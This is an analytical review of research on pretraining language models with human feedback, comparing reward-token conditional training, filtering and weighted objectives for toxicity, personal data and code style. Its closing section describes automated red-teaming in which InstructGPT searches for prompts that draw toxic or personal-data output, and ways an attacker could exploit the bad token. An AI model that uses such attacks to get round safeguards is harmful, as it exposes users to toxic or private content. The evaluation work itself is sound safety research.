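Better sentences get more weight in training, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the differences in weight larger. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) replaces the reward with the advantage, $A(x^i_j) = R(x^i) - V_\theta(x^i_j)$. Here $V_\theta$ is a running prediction of the segment's reward, which an extra output layer makes at each token:

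$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}(x) = \alpha \sum_{i,j} \log \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{\leq i}_{<j}) \exp\big(A(x^i_j)/\beta\big) - (1-\alpha) \sum_{i,j} \big[V_\theta(x^i_j) - R(x^i)\big]^2$$

The second sum trains the reward predictions, and $\alpha$ now balances the two sums. AWR gives a sentence more weight when its reward is higher than predicted, so a civil reply in an abusive thread gets more weight than a civil sentence in an encyclopedia.

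Both regression methods give every segment a positive weight, so the model still learns to write the bad ones. The settings made the weighting very gentle. For toxicity, RWR used a $\beta$ of 1, at which the insult from the bakery text keeps 39% of its weight. For personal data, it used a $\beta$ of 10. A 100-character sentence with one detected item has a reward of $-0.01$, and by the printed formula it would keep 99.9% of its weight. At that setting, RWR is nearly the same as standard pretraining. The researchers chose it through tuning, so the stronger weightings they tried presumably gave a worse trade-off, but the results provide little evidence of how well a forceful version of the method could work.

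### The two main measurements

To measure misalignment, Korbak and colleagues had each model write 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens without a prompt. They used a temperature of 0.7, which favors likelier tokens, and a top-p of 0.9, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Both settings make unusual output less common. The scorer used in training then rated every text, and the misalignment score is the average rating.

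An average toxicity score of 0.0141 could mean that about 1.4% of the texts are certainly toxic and the rest are harmless, or that every text scores slightly above zero. The researchers therefore also measured the worst score in a batch of 25 texts and the share of texts above a fixed score. These measures showed drops of similar size, and conditional training reduced the worst scores the most.

KL from GPT-3 stands in for capability. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, wrote 4,096 texts of up to 64 tokens. Every model then assigned a probability to the same texts:

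$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{GPT3}}, \pi_\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_{\text{GPT3}}(x_n)}{\pi_\theta(x_n)}$$

The result is low when the model assigns GPT-3's text about the same probability as GPT-3 does. For code, the reference was Codex, a 12-billion-parameter code model related to GPT-3. When testing the conditional models, the researchers put the good token before each text and, for code, also between lines.

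Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this measure favours models trained the way GPT-3 was. In principle the bias is severe, because GPT-3 imitates ordinary internet text and most ordinary sentences fail the strict toxicity threshold. A conditional model that produced only passing sentences after the good token would give the others zero probability, and its KL would be infinite. The study's KL values are finite, which shows that the good token strongly influences the real models' output but doesn't fully restrict it. A modest rise in KL doesn't prove that a model has lost ability, because part of the rise comes from the intended change in behaviour. The measure is more useful for identifying gross failures such as endless repetition, which the researchers say it detected.

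### Scores on the three preferences

Standard pretraining ended with an average toxicity score of 0.0141 and conditional training with 0.0011, about a 13-fold reduction. Conditional training had both the lowest toxicity and the lowest KL from GPT-3 of the five scored objectives. Filtering had the second-lowest toxicity. Unlikelihood training also cut toxicity substantially, while RWR and AWR improved only slightly on standard pretraining.

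On personal data, conditional training again had the best score, with 0.0013 detected items per character, or one in about 770 characters. At four characters per token, a text at the 128-token limit would contain about two thirds of an item on average, so the model still produced the kinds of items Scrubadub detects. Many of these are probably harmless mentions of people or places. Filtering had the second-best score but the largest capability penalty, measured by KL. Unlikelihood training barely helped on personal data, though it had worked on toxicity.

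On code style, by contrast, filtering achieved a better PEP8 score than conditional training but had the largest KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues describe this result inconsistently. In the caption of their main chart, they call conditional training strictly optimal for code style. In the main text, they place it only on the Pareto frontier, the set of methods that no other method beats on both measurements, and report that filtering has the better score. Korbak kept both descriptions in his thesis. If filtering did score better, the main text must be right, because a strictly optimal method would have the best value on each measurement.

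Filtering may have succeeded because code style is usually consistent within a file. A programmer who follows PEP8 on one line usually follows it on the next, and filtering selects files by such programmers, while line-by-line tags judge each line separately. The study does not test this explanation.

Scores under conditional training and filtering were still falling when training stopped, and Korbak and colleagues infer that more data would lower them further. That inference is reasonable, but all the training curves come from one model size and stop at 3.32 billion tokens.

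### LAMBADA, HumanEval and diversity

Because KL from GPT-3 is an indirect measure, the researchers also tested what the models could do. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when the final sentence alone does not provide enough context. Conditional training was slightly more accurate than standard pretraining for both the toxicity and personal-data models. The other methods mostly lost accuracy, especially on toxicity, where unlikelihood training did very badly, although it matched standard pretraining on personal data.

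HumanEval tested the code models by running each function they wrote against test cases. Scores were pass@10 and pass@100, the chance that at least one of 10 or 100 attempts is correct. All the scored objectives fell further behind standard pretraining here, except that filtering matched it on pass@100. Filtering, AWR and RWR did as well as or better than conditional training, and only unlikelihood training did clearly worse.

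The testing procedure may have contributed to this. The researchers blocked both reward tokens during HumanEval, so the model had to write code without the tags that preceded almost every line in training. A run that let the model generate the "good" token, as in the code-style test, would have shown how much blocking the tokens affected the result.

The code results favour filtering more than the paper's main claim suggests. In their conclusion, Korbak and colleagues name two exceptions to the superiority of conditional training, one concerning adversarial prompts and the other filtering's HumanEval result, but they do not list filtering's better style score. The only code measurement that favours tagging Python files over filtering them is KL from Codex, which is the weakest of the three.

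Conditional training also made the output somewhat less varied. The researchers measured variety by the entropy of single words across 2,048 generated texts, which is high when a model uses many different words with similar frequency. Conditional training and, to a lesser degree, filtering lowered this entropy, though neither caused much extra repetition within a text. The other three methods preserved variety but produced slightly more repetition. None of the methods caused the output to collapse. Bayes' rule predicts some loss of variety when a model is restricted to exceptionally safe sentences, but word entropy is too coarse to show which subjects went missing.

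### GLUE

GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tests, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers fine-tuned each toxicity and personal-data model separately on eight of these tests, with a new output layer for each, and repeated every fine-tuning three times. They left out the code models. GLUE involves no free writing, so it measures what a model learned about language rather than what it tends to say.

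| Pretraining objective | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 72.1 ± 0.74 | 72.1 ± 0.66 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 ± 0.60 | 72.5 ± 0.91 |
| Document filtering | 71.0 ± 0.47 | 71.4 ± 0.55 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 ± 0.39 | 72.9 ± 0.61 |
| AWR | 66.0 ± 0.83 | 72.7 ± 0.41 |
| RWR | 58.2 ± 1.57 | 70.1 ± 2.29 |

For comparison, a GPT-2 network with random parameters and no pretraining scored 53.4 after the same kind of fine-tuning, and OpenAI's GPT-2 small scored 76.0. Relative to the random network, standard pretraining on toxicity data raised the score by 18.7 points and conditional training raised it by 18.0.

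The average loss of 0.7 points on toxicity is within the noise, but one of the eight tests suggests a real loss. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the two standard models scored 77.9 and 78.4, and the conditional toxicity model scored 76.2. The three fine-tuning restarts of each model differed by far less than that gap. The conditional personal-data model scored 78.2, so the drop was specific to toxicity tagging. The error bars cover only restarts of fine-tuning, so they do not show how much the scores would change if someone repeated the pretraining.

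Conditional training scored only slightly higher than filtering on GLUE. For the toxicity models, the difference was 0.4 points, nearly all of it from CoLA, the grammaticality test, where conditional training scored 33.4 and filtering 29.9. On the other seven tests, the two methods had practically the same average, 76.9. At this scale, the GLUE results do not show the severe handicap from filtering that Korbak and colleagues argue for in motivating their method. On personal data, unlikelihood training and AWR both had slightly higher averages than conditional training.

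RWR and AWR probably had very low figures on toxicity because of their batch size. Both methods used a batch size of 1,024 on that task, against 64 for standard pretraining and conditional training. With a fixed number of tokens, the larger batch allows only a sixteenth as many updates. On personal data, where both methods used a batch size of 64, RWR's average was 12 points higher than on toxicity and AWR's was almost 7 points higher. The batch size came from tuning, so the comparison followed the study's rules, but the toxicity figures are not enough to conclude that weighting sentences by reward ruins a model's language ability.

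### How far the claim of little capability loss extends

Korbak and colleagues conclude that conditional training maintains the downstream performance of standard pretraining. The LAMBADA and GLUE results support this for these models, but the HumanEval results go against it. In their forum post, they are more careful, calling the three preferences "toy tasks" and saying only that the method can avoid a loss of capability for some preferences and some capabilities.

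Tests on a small model can understate or overstate how much the tags harm a model's abilities. A network of 124 million parameters cannot do much that a later developer would want to preserve, such as following long instructions or solving mathematical problems, so there was little for the tags to damage. The researchers sensibly chose benchmarks on which such a network could score above chance, but this excluded harder abilities. By comparison, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports experiments with 1.7 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, about 14 times the parameters and 180 times the text. However, a small network also has little spare capacity, so learning to write both good and bad text might harm its abilities more than it would harm a large network's.

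A base model's own output may also not be the right thing to compare, since few people use such a model without further training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes experiments that added increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, to the pretraining data. The base models became more toxic, but after the researchers steered them away from toxicity, the ones that had seen more toxic data were less toxic than the others. The paper suggests that the data gave them a clearer internal representation of toxicity. This fits the argument for keeping bad text in the corpus. It also means that a ranking of base models by toxicity may change in the next stage of development, which the 2023 comparison does not cover.

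### Grading with the scorer used in training

Detoxify was used both to choose which sentences got the good token and to score what the model wrote when given that token. Scrubadub and pycodestyle were used in the same way for personal data and code style. No other classifier or human judge rated the output. A model that learned to write toxic text that Detoxify misses, such as insults in words it doesn't recognise, would therefore get a perfect score.

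This matters more for some preferences than others. It hardly matters for code style, because pycodestyle applies written rules and the goal is to follow them. For personal data, the scorer is a rough substitute for the goal, so a model can improve its score by avoiding city names without protecting anyone. Toxicity is the hardest case, because the goal is a human judgement and the scorer is a network trained to predict it.

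Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, checked automatic toxicity scores against human ratings. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and made it less toxic in several ways, including filtering the training documents with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and using a separate classifier to reject toxic outputs. At least three annotators then rated each of 300 texts per setting, with high-scoring texts deliberately over-represented to provide enough of them to study.

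Methods that lowered the automatic toxicity score also lowered human ratings by roughly corresponding amounts, so the toxicity reduction in the 2023 comparison is probably real. Its size is less certain, because annotators and the classifier often disagreed about texts that the classifier still rated as toxic. After strong detoxification, annotators judged most texts with a Perspective score above 0.75 to be false positives. In the most heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations with a score above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

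This pattern arises because the classifier's mistakes make up a growing share of what it flags as a model writes less toxic text. An average of 0.0011 could consist largely of such mistakes. If so, small differences between methods near that level reflect Detoxify's errors more than the models' behaviour. Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering automatic scores further would reduce toxicity as people see it. Their own annotators agreed only partly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, which is typical for judgements of this kind. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

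### What filtering costs and whom a toxicity score disadvantages

Welbl and colleagues also measured how filtering harms language modeling, and this was the main result that Korbak's team cited against filtering. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. The model trained on those documents had about the same prediction loss as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size (417 million parameters), and its LAMBADA accuracy was 34.9%, down from 50.1% without filtering. Part of the rise in loss is desirable, because a filtered model should be worse at predicting toxic text. Loss rose by 34% on the most toxic documents, but it also rose by 7% on the least toxic ones.

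Filtering increased the model's loss more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering increased the loss more for the sentences about actresses. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, although the original model had predicted these best. The loss also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in what the dataset calls White-aligned English. The original model already predicted the African-American English tweets much worse, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77, probably because the dialect makes up only 0.07% of C4.

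The bias starts in the classifier. Words for minority groups are common in abusive comments, so a classifier trained on comments learns to associate the words themselves with toxicity. It also gives tweets in African-American English higher toxicity scores. This bias distorts the evaluation too. When Welbl and colleagues prompted their filtered model with tweets, its output was scored as toxic by the automatic measure more often after African-American English, at 22% against 14%. Human raters gave average toxicities of 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors as large as the difference.

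Conditional training could inherit this bias in a different form. The 2023 study used a version of Detoxify trained on data meant to reduce such unintended bias, which should help, but the threshold for a good token is so strict that tiny differences in score decide the label. If mentioning a group raises the score of a harmless sentence from 0.0004 to 0.002, the sentence loses its good token. The tagged model still trains on the sentence, so it keeps knowledge of the group that a filtered model may lose, but it would rarely mention the group when conditioned on the good token. Korbak and his co-authors argued against filtering partly because it can amplify social bias, but they did not measure which topics or dialects the good token suppresses.

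The study's capability measures would probably not have revealed such a gap. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's output lets every text through with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, then it raises the loss on a text of $n$ tokens by at most

$$-\frac{1}{n} \ln \varepsilon$$

per token. Take a filter that blocks 99 out of 100 texts about women. On a text of 100 tokens, the loss per token rises by at most 0.046. KL from GPT-3 is no more sensitive. If 1% of GPT-3's texts concerned a particular group and a model wrote such texts a hundred times less often than GPT-3 does, its KL would rise by only about 0.04. A large gap in loss is good evidence of bias, but a small one is poor evidence of fairness.

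Later classifiers address part of the problem by separating text about harm from harmful text. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) introduces HarmFormer, which classifies web pages as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. A history of lynching would count as topical, while a single toxicity score might put it next to a racist tirade. In a test labelled by another automatic system, 88% of the pages HarmFormer flagged as toxic had that label (precision), and it found 81% of the pages labelled toxic (recall). The test did not measure how often people would agree with HarmFormer.

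### Replication and the nearest outside check

No independent replication of the comparison on the same three preferences appears to have been published, although Korbak and colleagues released the scored datasets, the settings for every run and the eighteen trained models. Training a network of this size takes little compute by current standards. Rating the released models' output with a different toxicity classifier, or with human judges, would require no training.

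*Safety Pretraining* (2025) borrows parts of the 2023 design, but its special token marks only unsafe text. The procedure inserts the token at random positions in unsafe segments, up to 5% of the input length. There is no token for good text to condition on, so generation instead steers away from continuations in which the model expects the warning token. The results are relevant to the general idea of labelling bad text, but they cannot confirm the 2023 numbers.

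*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) provides the closest outside check. It reuses the toxicity test with the same sampling settings, 4,096 texts and classifier, but its labels are the web addresses of the sources. Starting generation from Wikipedia's address lowered the toxicity score of a standard model, and lowered it more in a model pretrained with addresses. Detoxify was not used to choose these labels, so the improvement cannot come from training a model on labels from the same classifier that scores it. The result supports the claim that a label seen throughout pretraining controls toxicity better than a prompt alone. However, it does not test labels made from scores, and Wikipedia's address prompts an encyclopedic style as well as politeness.

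## Tagging from the start compared with tagging only at the end

Korbak and colleagues trained each of the eighteen models in the main comparison on one objective throughout. To find out whether tags work as well when added late, as most corrections are, they also took copies of their standard models saved partway through training and switched them to the scored objectives.

### The switching runs

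The researchers copied the model after 50% and after 90% of the 3.32 billion training tokens. They then trained each copy on the remaining 1.66 billion or about 300 million tokens with one of the five scored objectives. The training data came in the same order as in the original runs, so a model tagged late was trained on the same text overall as one tagged throughout.

The researchers also restarted the learning-rate schedule at the switch, as is usual in fine-tuning, and tuned the learning rate and batch size again for every preference and objective. For toxicity, conditional training kept its pretraining values for both in the longer fine-tuning run. For personal data, it ended up with a fifth of the learning rate and twice the batch size, so it took smaller steps and half as many of them for the same text. This leaves more of the original model in place, which could explain part of the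 gap on personal data, but not the gap on toxicity.

### Adding tags to a trained model

A model trained on untagged text has no entry for the reward tokens in its vocabulary. Every token needs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. To predict the next token, the model compares its internal state $h$ with each embedding $e_w$:

$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(h^\top e_w)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(h^\top e_j)$$

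Stanford NLP's *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models* explains why the default initialization of new embeddings, random numbers close to zero, can ruin a model's predictions. A token with an embedding of exactly zero adds $\exp(0) = 1$ to the softmax sum. In some models the products $h^\top e_j$ are all large and negative, so the sum over the original tokens, $Z$, is far below 1 and the new token gets nearly all the probability. GPT-2 small, whose architecture the 2023 study used, has this problem. With three names from *The Lord of the Rings* added to its vocabulary, it continued a sentence about why dogs are great with "Aragorn" four times in a row.

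Starting the new token at the average of the existing embeddings fixes this. By Jensen's inequality, its contribution to the sum is then at most $Z/n$, so its initial probability is at most $1/(n+1)$, or about 1 in 50,000 for a vocabulary of GPT-2's size. Korbak and colleagues started both reward tokens at this average and added a little Gaussian noise ($\epsilon = 0.01$).

This guarantee covers only text that contains no new tokens, but conditional training puts one before almost every sentence. At first the model barely distinguishes the good token from the bad one, because both start near the same average. It must also learn to predict a tag at each sentence boundary, where it previously gave tags almost no probability. Korbak and colleagues saw a notable drop in both alignment and capabilities over the first 100 million tokens after the switch.

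That is 6% of the longer run but about a third of the shorter one. The result for 300 million tokens therefore partly reflects the training needed to learn the tags. Labels made of ordinary words, like the quality phrases in *Introspective X Training*, need no new embeddings and might avoid some of this training.

### Scores after a late start

For personal data, the paper gives final scores for conditional training in all three arrangements.

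| Part of training with tags | Tagged tokens | Detected items per character |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Last half | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Last tenth | about 300 million | 0.0023 |

The paper's text labels the last of these runs "3.3B tokens". That would be the entire training budget, but the design leaves about 300 million tokens for this run. A caption in the paper gives 330 million, so "3.3B" is probably a typo for "330M".

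The same passage describes tagging throughout as "two to three times more effective" than fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. The ratio of the printed scores is about 1.8, and it stays below 2 even allowing for rounding. The claim could still hold if "effective" refers to the reduction from the standard model's score and that score was between 0.0028 and 0.0033, but the paper does not define the word.

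For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues report a significant gap in the same direction. They show it only in charts and give no final scores for the late-tagged models, so its size is harder to state. The gap was wider for the shorter run. Tagging throughout also did better on code style, though they base their argument on the other two preferences. Results with adversarial prompts were similar for toxicity and personal data.

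Starting early tended to help most with the objectives that reduced misalignment most. This is partly to be expected, because a late start can't remove much benefit from an objective that provides little over a full run. Reward-weighted regression, for example, barely improved on standard pretraining even when used throughout.

### How the design treats fine-tuning

The late phases took 10% and 50% of the training budget, far more than the 0.1% to 1.6% spent on fine-tuning in earlier work that Korbak and colleagues cite. Even 1.6% of 3.32 billion tokens is only 53 million, so a run of that length would have ended before the model recovered from the new vocabulary. Fine-tuning did worse than tagging from the start despite the extra length.

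The choice of text was less favorable to the late phase. It used the same web pages and code as pretraining, while developers normally fine-tune on examples that people wrote or selected for the purpose. A few million tokens of good answers may teach a model more about how to behave than the same amount of tagged web text.

The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning. The researchers tried it with a KL penalty but dropped it because the results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. Those results are weak evidence of how a well-tuned version would have done, especially as reinforcement learning was already the best-known way of training on human feedback. The experiment therefore shows that early tagging beat late supervised training on scored text, but not that it beats RLHF.

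### The Fresh Start Hypothesis

Korbak and his co-authors explain the gap with the Fresh Start Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns desirable behaviour more easily than it forgets undesirable behaviour. They concede that they have no strong evidence for it, only indirect support from studies in which language models retained much of their earlier training data while learning new tasks, with larger models forgetting less. If the same applies to undesirable behaviour, correcting it late will get harder as models grow. However, the forgetting in those studies was a side effect of other training, and a model may forget faster when it is trained to forget.

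The hypothesis does not fit conditional training well, because conditional training keeps toxic sentences in the training loss and never trains the model to forget them. A model tagged only late in training has to divide what it already writes into two modes. For conditional training, the hypothesis would have to be that a model learns two modes from the start more easily than it splits one mode later. Evidence about memorised text is barely relevant to that claim.

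The larger difficulty is that timing and quantity changed together. The model trained with tags throughout saw twice as much tagged text as the model trained with tags for the last half, and about ten times as much as the one trained with tags for the last tenth. The amount alone could explain any of the gaps, without any separate benefit from tagging from the start. Korbak and colleagues themselves conclude that alignment is "closely tied to the quantity of human feedback" a model receives.

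The three personal-data scores are rounded and come from runs with different learning rates, so they cannot show whether tagging from the start helps beyond providing more tagged text. The score falls by 0.0005 as the tagged text grows by about 1.4 billion tokens, and by another 0.0005 as it grows by about 1.7 billion more. This is close to a straight line, which one might see if only the amount of tagged text mattered. But returns to data usually diminish. A power law through the two late-tagged runs predicts a score of about 0.0016 for a model tagged throughout. The actual score was 0.0013, and the early start might explain the difference.

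It would be better to compare the two models after the same amount of tagged text. At its halfway point, the model tagged from the start had trained on 1.66 billion tagged tokens, as many as the late-tagged model had by the end. If its score at that point was already lower than the late-tagged model's final score, the untagged phase probably did harm. The paper plots both training curves but does not make this comparison, which would put the model tagged from the start at a slight disadvantage because its learning rate was still falling.

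One experiment in the appendix does use equal quantities. For toxicity, the researchers tagged the first 1.6 billion tokens, then switched to standard training, and compared this with a run in the reverse order. The model trained with tags first should be less toxic than the other if early training has a lasting effect, and more toxic if the latest training dominates. The paper shows the results as two curves, without final scores, and does not discuss them in the text, although this is the study's most direct test of order.

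In the second half of its training, the tags-first model trains on toxic sentences with no tag in front of them, and the good token never appears. A bad score could therefore mean that the model had stopped associating the token with good behaviour, even if it could still behave well. A good score would show that a tag can still work after 1.6 billion tokens of training without it, which would be useful to a developer who wants to tag only part of a corpus.

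### Later studies of timing

Two studies from 2026 vary the timing in much larger models, though neither uses a good token. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, the one closer to reward tokens, combines three interventions: harmful pages rewritten to explain the harm, dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and the warning token from *Safety Pretraining*. It introduces all three together after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and trains a fourth model only on safe text throughout.

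The best starting point depended on how the researchers generated text. With standard sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% completed harmful requests least often, and the model with only safe text did worst. The researchers also used SafeBeam, a search that keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning token. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% worked best. It remained best after instruction tuning and after fine-tuning on school mathematics, which can weaken safety training even though the material is harmless.

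The relevant result here is SafeBeam's, because it is the only part of this study that steers with a tag. That result supports early tagging, and the paper suggests that longer exposure gives the model a more reliable link between the token and harmful text. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations also separated safe from harmful text best when the tags were present from the start.

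The study acknowledges that earlier starts also meant more intervention data, but argues that timing must matter in its own right because more data did not consistently make models safer. This argument holds for standard sampling, where the model with the most intervention data was not the safest, but not for the main SafeBeam results, where the earliest start had both the most tagged text and the best scores. Against optimised attack strings, however, SafeBeam did better with starts at 20% and 60% than with a start at 0%.

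The study also cannot test the Fresh Start Hypothesis. Before the interventions began, its models were trained only on safe text, whereas the 2023 models were trained on the raw corpus, which included insults. Models with a delayed start therefore had no comparable bad behaviour to unlearn. Later papers nevertheless describe the findings more broadly. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites the study for the claim that earlier interventions produce more robust models, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites it among evidence that behaviours from pretraining are harder to remove later than the reverse. Delayed starts gave better results under standard sampling, which does not fit the first claim.

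Early interventions did not visibly reduce capabilities. The average score over seven benchmarks was 37.2% when interventions started at 0% of pretraining and 36.1% with safe text only. Most of the difference came from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the scores were 12.7% and 6.0%, possibly because the rewritten pages preserved facts that filtering removed.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a much smaller advantage for starting early. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, without reward tokens. About 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems that face a tempting harmful option and decline it. They then tested whether the models, acting as AI assistants, chose an aligned or a misaligned action. The rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% on questions whose scenarios the documents covered. It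 also fell from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents, so the models had learned more than the particular answers.

The effect lasted after all models went through the same instruction tuning and the same training on preferred answers. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. This is good evidence that pretraining data can affect how a finished assistant behaves, a question the 2023 study of base models left open.

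In a comparison of timing, a model trained with synthetic documents throughout had a misalignment rate of 13.2% after post-training. Adding the documents only in a final extra billion tokens gave a rate of 15.2%, with about a tenth as many documents. Before post-training, late insertion had the larger effect. It also lowered general benchmark scores less, with an average of 0.47, compared with 0.45 for documents throughout and 0.49 for the ordinary model. Each condition had only one training run, so a gap of two points may be noise.

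Another of their results conflicts with the Fresh Start Hypothesis. A model that had read documents about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining did worse than the ordinary model on the covered questions before post-training, at 51%, but better after the same post-training. Early exposure to bad examples had not made the behaviour harder to correct. Tice and colleagues suggest it may have made the behaviour easier for post-training to target.

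These results do not transfer directly to reward tokens. A few hundred million tokens of stories can teach a model how an AI assistant behaves, but that is fairly narrow. With a reward token, the model has to learn what the token means across every subject in the corpus and how to write differently after it. That may take much more text, and the 100-million-token setback in the 2023 runs suggests that even introducing the tag sets training back.

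Late training may also be easier to undo. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that small amounts of later conflicting data could override what a model had learned from alignment data in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The experiments used few random seeds and mostly one simple setting.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compared the two schedules more directly, using written safety reflections, in which the model judges whether text is safe. With reflections in both pretraining and post-training, the model identified 91.2% of unsafe responses, against 80.4% with reflections in post-training alone, but it also raised slightly more false alarms. Further fine-tuning quickly stopped the model from reflecting if it had learned to do so only in post-training, while reflection learned in both stages lasted longer. However, the model trained with reflections in both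 stages had also seen more of them, because they appeared across the whole pretraining corpus, so the early start may not explain the difference. Testing this would require giving the other model as many reflections in post-training as the first had seen in both stages together.

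## Tests with adversarial prompts

The toxicity and personal-data scores in the 2023 comparison come from text the models generated without a prompt. A hostile user can choose the prompt, so Korbak and colleagues also used automated red-teaming, which searches for prompts that make each model produce undesirable text.

### The automated search

The attacker was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. It worked from a pool of prompts. For toxicity, the researchers started the pool with the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings for testing whether models produce toxic continuations. For personal data and code style, they wrote the first prompts by hand. Each round had three steps:

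1. The model under attack writes 512 replies to each new prompt $a$. The average misalignment score of the replies is the prompt's score, $u(a)$.
2. The program draws four prompts from the pool, with chances proportional to $\exp(u(a)/\beta)$, so that more effective prompts are more likely to be drawn.
3. InstructGPT receives the four prompts as the first items of a list, with an instruction that describes the failure to aim for, and writes the next item. It does this 20 times, and all the results go into the pool.

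Korbak and colleagues ran ten separate searches for every model and preference. Each search lasted ten rounds and added about 200 prompts to a pool. The main result is the average score over all the prompts in the pool.

The search was weaker against models that were already safe. For toxicity, $\beta$ was 0.1 for every model. The best prompt against the standard model scored 0.96, so it was almost 15,000 times as likely to be used as an example as a prompt that scored zero. The best prompt against the conditional model scored 0.16 and was only five times as likely. InstructGPT therefore got less guidance about what worked against the conditional model. The researchers had also tuned the number of examples and the number of new prompts to get the worst replies from the standard model. The fixed $\beta$ and this tuning probably make the safer models look somewhat more robust than an attack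 tuned to each model would.

### Average scores after ten rounds

Conditional training and filtering were the most robust objectives overall. On toxicity and personal data, the conditional models' average scores after ten rounds were up to ten times lower than the standard models'. In their forum post, Korbak and colleagues add that the conditional models scored much lower after ten rounds than the standard models did after one.

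Unlikelihood training, which penalises a model for predicting bad segments, was by far the most robust objective on toxicity but the least robust on personal data. The best adversarial prompt found against it for toxicity scored only 0.008. At that level, the search was close to random, because the best prompt was only 8% more likely to be drawn than a useless one. The toxicity result is probably real, though, because the model was also unusually robust on a fixed set of difficult prompts, a test that did not use the search. This robustness came with very poor LAMBADA accuracy.

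Scores for all five objectives were still rising after the tenth round. Korbak and colleagues conclude that their models are not safe in every setting. Bayes' rule predicts this, because the good token only shifts the odds and a sufficiently adversarial prompt can outweigh it.

The researchers also attacked models that had received tags only late in training. The model tagged throughout was always more robust than the one tagged for the last 330 million tokens, and it tended to be more robust than the one tagged for the last 1.6 billion. On personal data, the model tagged throughout took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one. Because it started with a lower score, it would have taken longer to reach any given level even if both scores had risen at the same speed, so the attack did not necessarily work ten times more slowly on it. The model tagged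 throughout had also seen more tagged text.

### The strongest single prompts

An average over the pool includes many prompts that achieved little, but a real attacker needs only one that works and can use it repeatedly. Korbak and colleagues list the most effective prompts they found against the standard and conditional models, and the results for these prompts are less favourable to conditional training than the average is.

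| Preference | Standard pretraining | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (probability) | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal data (items per character) | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Code style (violations per character) | 0.41 | 0.71 |

The conditional model resisted prompts designed to elicit toxic text much better than the standard model, which replied with toxic text almost every time to the best prompt against it. Still, the best prompt against the conditional model raised its toxicity score to 0.16, about 145 times its average without a prompt, and so removed most of the protection that the unprompted score suggests.

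For personal data, the most effective prompts against the conditional model were lists of placeholder email addresses. A score of 0.058 means one detected item every 17 characters, roughly what one would expect if the model continued the list. Scrubadub counts invented addresses as well as real ones, so the score does not show that the model revealed anything about a real person. The three best prompts against the standard model included no such list, but each model faced its own set of prompts, and the standard model might have scored just as badly if the search had found one.

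The code-style scores have a different problem: for this preference alone, the researchers scored the prompt and the reply together, so an attacker could raise the score by writing bad code in the prompt. The best prompt against the conditional model contains about 0.7 style violations per character by a hand count, and the best prompt against the standard model about 0.4. The measured scores are almost identical, at 0.71 and 0.41. The replies must have continued in the same poor style, or they would have diluted the scores. But the difference between the scores mostly reflects which prompts InstructGPT happened to write, so it is not good evidence that the conditional model writes worse code under attack.

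### Where the good token stood

In all of these tests, the good token came before the adversarial prompt, not before the reply. The toxicity and personal-data prompts were meant to be incomplete sentences, which would put the token in its usual place, at the start of the sentence the model has to finish. But the first half of that sentence may already contain an insult, and the model then has to continue a sentence that would almost never have received a good token in training.

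If the prompt is a complete sentence, the reply begins a new one with no good or bad token directly before it. Only the bad token was blocked, so the model could write another good token but did not have to. Inserting a good token at the start of the reply and at every later sentence boundary would have been a stronger defence and easy to test, but the published red-teaming results do not include it.

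### Output under the bad token

An attacker might also start the model from the bad token. Korbak says toxic text tends to follow, but the paper gives no score for it, and the researchers had not systematically compared the two modes' capabilities.

The tendency is stronger than the training data would explain. If 95% of sentences carry the bad token, as Korbak recalled, starting with that token can make any sentence at most about 5% more likely than without tags. An ideal model's average toxicity in bad mode would therefore be at most about 0.015, compared with 0.0141 for standard pretraining. Either the token affected the small models more than its frequency justifies, or fewer than 95% of sentences were tagged bad.

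In the comments on the post by Korbak and colleagues, someone responded to the proposal to delete the bad token before release by suggesting a stronger measure, blocking the whole direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to the token's embedding. A commenter also suggested that subtracting the embedding might sometimes be enough. Nobody in the discussion reported trying either method.

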